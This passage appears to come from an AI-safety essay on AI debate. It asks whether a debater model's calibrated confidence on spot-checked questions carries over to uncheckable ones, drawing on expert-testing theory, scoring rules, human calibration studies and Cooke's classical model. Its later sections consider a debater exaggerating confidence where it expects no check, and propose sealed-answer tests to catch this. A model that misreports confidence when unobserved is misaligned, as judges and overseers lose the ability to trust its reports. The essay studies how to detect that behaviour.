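Later researchers extended this result far beyond calibration. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* summarises the common conclusion of nine papers on the problem. If a test reliably passes an expert who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly, someone who knows nothing can also pass it by choosing forecasts strategically. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out that these results usually require the true expert to pass the test no matter what process generates the data. A tester can test effectively by starting with prior beliefs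 about which processes are likely and accepting a small chance of failing a true expert.

Track records can still be useful despite these theorems. To hedge, a forecaster needs a long series of results, each arriving before the next forecast, and the funder's protocol doesn't provide that. Hedging also produces calibration without knowledge, so the forecaster gets little or no credit for resolution. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test expertise with the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

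But the Brier score doesn't provide a pass mark, because honest debaters score worse on harder questions. Someone who knows only that 95% of easy claims are true can say 95% every time and score about 0.05, while an honest expert predicting fair coin flips would score 0.25, which is much worse. Comparing debaters on the same questions avoids this problem because they face the same uncertainty.

### Comparing two debaters on the same questions

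A debate judge only has to decide which debater to believe, which can be much easier than certifying either one as an expert. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert without prior knowledge of those probabilities.

For each expert, the test multiplies together the probabilities the expert gave to what actually happened on each question. The expert with the larger product wins. In the earlier example, the honest debater gives answer A a 70% chance and its opponent gives it 1%. If A is true, the ratio of the two products moves by a factor of 70 in the honest debater's favour. If B is true, it moves by a factor of only 3.3 in the opponent's favour, because the opponent gave B 99% and the honest debater gave it 30%. One question where A is true therefore more than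 makes up for three where B is true.

The comparison takes longer when debaters give the same answers and differ only in confidence. If both are right 75% of the time, but one states 75% confidence and the other 95%, the ratio takes about 13 checks to reach 20 to 1, as it did for the ideal judge.

Comparison with a better-informed rival can expose a forecaster who would pass any test alone. Suppose that before each flip someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. An expert who can't see the choice says 50% every time. No test of that expert alone would reveal a problem, because half of the flips land heads. An expert who can see the choice says 90% or 10%, and after about eight flips on average, the evidence favors this expert by 20 to 1.

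The uninformed expert can escape detection only by making nearly the same forecasts as the informed one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, proved a version of this that limits how long detection takes. With high probability, either the two experts' forecasts are close on all but a fixed number of questions, or the paper's version of the test strongly favours the informed expert. That number depends only on how precise the tester wants to be. A judge loses little by trusting an uninformed expert on questions where the two forecasts are nearly the same.

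Kavaler and Smorodinsky also found that the original test has a weakness: it declares a winner however small the lead. Suppose the true chance of an event is 99%. The informed expert says 99%, the other says 100%, and they agree on everything afterwards. The event happens 99% of the time, and the test then picks the wrong expert on a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 to 1. Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose reporting each expert's share of the combined likelihood instead, which here would be 49.7% for the informed expert and 50.3% for the other. A judge should likewise see the ratio along with the winner's name.

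A debater can win the comparison against a worse rival and still be overconfident. If the chance of rain is always 50%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 10%, the test will favour the one who says 60%, even though that is too high.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also discuss a test by Feinberg and Stewart called cross-calibration, which checks each combination of forecasts separately. A judge could collect the spot-checks where one debater said 70% for A and the other said 99% for B, and see how often A was true. The judge wants to know this frequency when the same disagreement arises on a target question. But if each debater can choose among five probabilities, there are 25 combinations, and 100 spot-checks average only four per combination. Kavaler and Smorodinsky showed in *On comparison of experts* (2017) that cross-calibration can also fail to separate two forecasters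 who disagree only once, even when that disagreement proves one of them wrong.

### Two copies of one model

Two copies of one model share their training, so the assumption that only one expert is informed usually fails for them. If they choose their own answers, they will often state similar probabilities, and the ratio will stay near 1. This is harmless if both are calibrated, but the test can't detect an error that both copies make. If both say 95% and are right 75% of the time, for example, the ratio will still stay near 1.

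Assigning the copies opposite sides can make the test misleading. If each copy assigns 99% probability to the answer it was given, a single result favours the copy that happened to get the true side by 99 to 1.

A more useful rival would be the same model with its confidence figures corrected. A developer could use one set of spot-checks to learn that claims the model makes with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, then score both the original 95% and the corrected 75% on a fresh set. If the corrected figure scores better, the model is overconfident. A model from another developer could also be the rival, although models trained on similar material may share many mistakes.

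Neither debater will know the true probabilities, so the guarantee about finding an informed expert won't strictly apply. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* describes a method that doesn't require either forecaster to know them. It estimates the difference between two forecasters' scores over time, with a margin of error that remains valid however often the judge checks the results and whenever they stop. The judge would learn which debater has scored better so far, and how much of the difference could be due to chance.

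### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on the marker knowing what happened. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. At first they thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in all these cases. They also found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

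Suppose that a debater says 99% and is right 99% of the time, but the key gives the wrong answer to 2% of two-way questions, at random. That is probably optimistic for problems this hard, since several errors in 50 is more than 2%. The key will mark the debater right on

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 97.04%

of questions, so its apparent error rate almost triples, from 1% to 2.96%.

The table compares this debater with one that gives the same answers but understates its confidence at 97%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to the marked answer. Lower scores are better.

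| Stated confidence | Brier, correct key | Brier, 2% key errors | Logarithmic, correct key | Logarithmic, 2% key errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (honest) | 0.0099 | 0.0291 | 0.056 | 0.146 |
| 97% | 0.0103 | 0.0287 | 0.065 | 0.133 |

Under both rules, a debater that reports its confidence honestly scores better than one that understates it if the key is correct, but worse with the flawed key. With the flawed key, understating its confidence would reduce the honest debater's penalty by only about 1% under the Brier score, but by about 9% under the logarithmic score, which is more sensitive because its penalty has no upper limit. If the key wrongly marks a 99% claim as false, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty rises to 9.2 at 99.99% and is infinite at 100%. The Brier score is therefore the safer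 reward when the key may contain errors.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test has the same sensitivity, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. With this key, it would eventually favour the debater that says 97%. A judge who trusted the key would need an average of about 236 checks to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the honest debater was overconfident.

Rechecking the answers marked wrong would help a great deal. About two thirds of this debater's apparent errors are errors in the answer key, and a marker would have to recheck only three answers in a hundred to find them. But this misses cases where the key and the debater give the same wrong answer. That was unlikely in the physics problems, whose answers were hard-to-guess numbers. On a question with only two possible answers, a wrong key always matches a wrong answer, so the marker should also recheck a random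 sample of the answers marked right.

If the marker knows the key's error rate, *e*, the program can correct for it. A debater that gives its answer a probability *c* of being right is implying that the key will agree with probability

*c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e*

If a debater's 99% confidence in a claim is accurate and checks have a 2% error rate, a check has a 97.04% chance of marking the claim true. The program can apply the Brier score to this figure instead of the stated 99%, and the debater still does best by stating the probability it believes.

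This correction assumes that errors in the key are random, but on research questions they probably cluster where the experts who wrote the key share a mistaken belief. A debater that knows better will lose points there for being right. Training on such a key could teach the debater to predict what the experts believe instead of what is true. No scoring rule can prevent that, because every rule compares the debater's claim with the key.

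## Whether a record on checkable questions predicts honesty on uncheckable ones

The research funder in the earlier example has to assume very little about its debaters, because its spot-checks are a random sample of the whole list. If 30 of 40 checked claims that a debater made at 95% confidence prove right, the debater is probably right on between 60% and 90% of the other claims on the list that it made at that confidence.

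That reasoning doesn't cover a target question that could never have been drawn for a spot-check. For such a question, the judge has to assume that the debater states its confidence as accurately as it did on the spot-checks. That assumption can fail in two ways, and almost all the evidence concerns the first. The debater's self-knowledge may not carry over, so that it honestly reports 90% confidence on a kind of question where it is right only 60% of the time. Or it may know its chances and exaggerate them because nobody can catch it.

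A judge who uses the record only to decide which of two debaters deserves more trust has to assume that their ranking on checkable questions also holds on uncheckable ones. Reading a debater's "99%" as 60% requires the stronger assumption that the debater exaggerates by the same amount on both kinds of question.

### Overconfidence in the same people on different subjects

Psychologists have asked whether a jury could use a quiz with known answers to judge how far to trust a witness's confidence. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, had two people address a psychology class and had one of them hand out a general-knowledge quiz. Two to seven days later, 117 of the students answered questions about the two visitors, such as the colour of a speaker's shirt. They rated their confidence in every answer from 25% to 100%.

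The students were overconfident by 16 percentage points on the quiz and 19 points about the event they had seen. Those who were more overconfident on the quiz tended to be more overconfident about the event, with a correlation of 0.34. In a second experiment, with 96 students and a film clip, the correlation was only 0.17. Overconfidence on the quiz therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in overconfidence about the event in the first experiment and about 3% in the second. Bornstein and Zickafoose still suggested giving witnesses such a quiz, so that jurors could be more cautious about those who did very badly on it.

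Much of the consistency came from students habitually choosing high or low numbers. Students who were more confident on the quiz were also more confident about the visitors (a correlation of 0.33), but those who got more quiz answers right did not clearly remember the visitors better (0.09). A debater with a similar habit might say 95% on every subject. It would look calibrated on subjects it knew well and overconfident on the rest.

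In the second experiment, some students learned before the questions about the film that they had been overconfident on the quiz, or that people generally are. Their average confidence was 56%, compared with 69% for students who heard neither, and their overconfidence was 6 points instead of 17. But their calibration scores were no better, and they were no better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that a calibration score is very noisy when 50 answers are spread over 16 possible confidence levels. Still, the result suggests that a penalty for overconfidence might teach a debater to lower all its confidence figures without teaching it which claims are more doubtful.

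How much a person exaggerates can also vary by subject. In *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*, Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012) showed 53 students a film of a bank robbery, then asked them general-knowledge questions followed by questions about the robbery. After the researchers dropped two very easy general-knowledge questions, accuracy was similar on both sets.

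| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 47% | 46% | 1 point |
| The robbery | 53% | 43% | 10 points |

A judge who had seen only the quiz results would have concluded that these people's confidence needed no correction. The extra confidence was mainly on wrong answers, where it does the most harm. So a ranking of people may carry over weakly between subjects, but the correction a judge would apply to any one of them may not carry over at all.

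### Three years of geopolitical forecasts

People can stay well calibrated for years under good conditions. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The 344 questions ranged from papal succession to North Korean nuclear tests. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

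In the first month, the forecasters' average confidence was 59.0% and their accuracy was 57.0%. In the last month, the figures were 76.4% and 76.1%. This suggests that their confidence kept pace with their accuracy as the questions changed. It isn't evidence that the forecasters improved, because the questions were different, and those with more years of experience were about as well calibrated as the rest. But they were overconfident at the top of the scale, where most of a debater's confidence levels are likely to fall. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time.

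The tournament also provides some evidence of transfer. Before forecasting, some volunteers took an hour of online training, which included a knowledge test with feedback on their confidence. Among people who worked alone, average overconfidence was 2.0 points with the training and 4.3 without it, and the benefit lasted through the year. But the training also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several opinions, so the knowledge test may have contributed little.

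These forecasters received regular Brier scores, and nobody rewarded them for persuading a judge. IARPA chose questions with unambiguous outcomes that would generally be known within a year. The tournament is therefore evidence about calibration across many topics, but only ones on which the forecasters expected a score.

### How Cooke weights experts by their answers to seed questions

Risk analysts have relied on something like a track record for decades. When engineers need a figure they can't get from data, such as the chance of a rare accident, they often ask a panel of experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight those experts by their answers to "seed questions", which are questions from the same field whose true values are known or become known later. In one study of food poisoning, one seed question was how many of 11,277 ground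 beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

Cooke (2022) sets out the method, known as the classical model, in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. In its simplest common form, an expert gives three figures for each quantity, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

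The calibration score measures how well the results fit those shares. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *p*ᵢ the expected share for an interval and *s*ᵢ the actual share, the analyst calculates

*r* = 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The analyst uses a chi-square distribution to find the score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *r* at least this large by bad luck. Higher scores are better, and a score near 0 means that such an expert would rarely get an *r* this large.

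The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's answer with a flat spread of probability over the range of plausible values. If the expert gives probability *p*ᵢ to an interval that covers a share *w*ᵢ of that range, the score for one question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ). The analyst averages this score over the seed questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Software normally picks the cutoff that gives the weighted panel the best score. The panel's answer on a target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

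Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, they all give 50 as the middle figure every time and differ only in how wide a range they give. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert's range | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 80% |
| 40 to 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
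| 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

The third expert's ranges are a quarter as wide as the first expert's, but that doesn't come close to making up for missing six true values out of ten. Cooke designed the product so that calibration decides most of the weight. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands.

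Even with ten questions, an overconfident expert can outscore a well-calibrated one. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten.

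Cooke objects to ranking experts by adding up Brier-type scores. His example bears on what a judge needs to carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Two forecasters give the same spread of rain probabilities, from 5% to 95%, over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly underconfident, because it never rains when they say less than 50% and always rains when they say more. Yet the second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

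The second forecaster is more useful to a debate judge who only has to pick a side, since a judge who followed them would never be wrong. But the judge has to learn from the record that "55%" means certain rain, and that may not hold on other questions. A calibrated forecaster's figures need no such correction, so the judge has to assume one less thing about how the record applies to other questions.

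### Whether the weights work on new questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and whether the weights work on questions that the analyst didn't use to set them. To test whether they work on new questions, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. The weighted panel beat a panel with equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If each study were a coin flip, the weighted panel would win at least 9 about 21% of the time.

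In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen raised, but argued that testing the weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and a fair coin has landed heads five times and tails five times. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail leaves five heads and four tails, so the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Each removal shifts weight toward the expert who did worse on the removed question.

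Cooke instead split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Later work set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and averaged the results over every possible choice of that 80%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, and *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the set to 49.

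| Test | Questions used to set the weights | Times the weights beat equal weighting | Chance of this if the weights made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 | 21% |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 | 0.1% |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 | 0.1% |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 | Under 0.0001% |

The 26 comparisons came from 13 studies, each used twice, so they are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. The 49 studies also include the earlier 33. Cooke has an obvious interest in the method and took part in all three favourable tests. The pattern is still fairly convincing, and results from an outside group, Lin and Cheng, are at least mixed. They removed one question at a time in 28 studies and found a significant advantage for the weights, but found none when they used 40 studies.

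The advantage of weighting shrinks on new questions. In the 33 studies, the weighted panel's combined score was typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted panel on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on questions held back. In one study, about San Diego, the weighted panel scored better on the original questions but worse on new ones, however many questions the analysts used to set the weights.

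The gain also came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. Over the 49 studies, the weighted panel's calibration score on new questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panel and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated one. The weighted panel was slightly less calibrated but considerably more informative, which doesn't quite suit a debate judge, who wants a record mainly to protect against false certainty.

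Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the experts were equally good, the panel's actual average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20 of them. So some experts are consistently better than others across seed questions.

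This doesn't settle whether they are better on the target questions. An expert who was tired or careless throughout the seed questions would look consistently bad in the shuffling test, but might do much better on the questions that follow. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to the targets if the differences depend on the circumstances in which experts answered the seed questions. In a few studies, someone later observed the target quantities, but usually nobody can observe them, which is why the analysts needed experts.

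The experts also had much less reason to cheat than a debater, who may win by feigning certainty about uncheckable questions. They may well have known which questions were the targets, since existing data can't answer those, but a panel member gains little by feigning certainty about them.

### Language models outside their training questions

The clearest numbers on language models come from the experiment by Damani and colleagues described earlier. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, adding the Brier score to the reward narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by 92% on the kind of question used in training, but by only 54% on other kinds.

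So calibration training carried over only in part, leaving a large gap of 0.21 on other kinds of question. If the gap came entirely from overconfidence, a typical claim made with 90% confidence would be right only 69% of the time, while a judge who had seen the model's record on the familiar questions would expect nearly 90%. Training on a wider variety of questions may narrow the gap, but this comparison doesn't test that.

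Changing the form of a question can lower a model's accuracy. *More Debate, Same Evidence* describes a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether evidence supported claims from Wikipedia. The panel was right about 80.9% of single claims. When the researcher joined claims from the same collection in groups of four and asked whether the evidence supported all of them, the panel was right 50.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. It recognised fewer than 4% of the groups that were fully supported.

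Those figures measure only accuracy, so the agents' confidence could in principle have fallen to match. But the drop in accuracy matters for debate because research questions often depend on several claims. A debater that is right about 90% of single claims would be right about all four of a set of independent claims only 66% of the time. If its spot-checks all concern single claims, the judge can't tell from its record whether it lowers its confidence when an answer depends on several.

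Neither experiment put models under the pressure that matters most here. Damani and colleagues' model had no judge to persuade, so it gained nothing by sounding more confident on questions it predicted would not be scored. A debater rewarded both for winning and for calibration on spot-checks has conflicting incentives, and only the incentive to win remains where there are no checks.

### Hiding answers and revealing them later

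Researchers can't directly test whether a debater's record on checkable questions predicts its honesty on truly uncheckable ones, because they need to know the answer to score its confidence. Every result in this section has this limit, including the favourable ones.

The nearest substitute for an uncheckable question is one that looks uncheckable to the debater but whose answer someone else holds or will learn later. For example, a laboratory could seal the results of unpublished experiments until the debate is over. Researchers could then compare the debater's answers to questions that look checkable with its answers to questions that don't, which goes further than making spot-checks resemble target questions as a deterrent. If they also vary the subject, they can separate the effect of looking checkable from the effect of the subject, either of which could make a record misleading.

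| Subject | Debater expects a check | Debater expects no check |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the record | Starting point for comparison | A larger gap suggests exaggeration where it can't be caught |
| New | A larger gap suggests poor self-knowledge | Both problems may appear together |

Suppose a debater always states 95% confidence. If it is right 95% of the time on familiar questions and 80% of the time on new ones, whether or not it expects a check, its ability to judge its own accuracy hasn't carried over to the new questions, and the developer can respond with more varied training. If it is right 95% of the time when it expects a check and 80% of the time when it doesn't, on equally difficult questions, more training on obvious spot-checks would probably not help. The researchers would need a fair number of answers in each group, since by the earlier calculation even an ideal judge needs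 about 43 checks to tell a debater that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

This design works only if the debater believes that nobody will be able to check its answers. If it suspects that the sealed answers will come out, it may treat the test as a spot-check and behave as it would on checkable questions. Telling it that nobody will ever know the answer would be a lie, and a debater that learned to expect such lies would make later tests harder to interpret. It is better to choose questions that look uncheckable without researchers having to lie, such as one about a private record whose owner has agreed to open it afterwards.

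A bad result from this test would be much more informative than a good one. If a debater exaggerates when it thinks nobody will check, the judge has a strong reason to ignore its stated confidence on target questions. If it doesn't exaggerate, it may be honest, or it may have recognized that its answers could be checked. Researchers could learn a little more by ordering questions by how hard the answers are to obtain, from a minute's lookup to a year of laboratory work. If the debater exaggerates steadily more as answers get harder to obtain, there is reason to expect even more exaggeration on questions that nobody can ever check. If the exaggeration doesn't increase, honesty on those questions is more plausible, though a debater that exaggerates only when a check is impossible would produce the same result.
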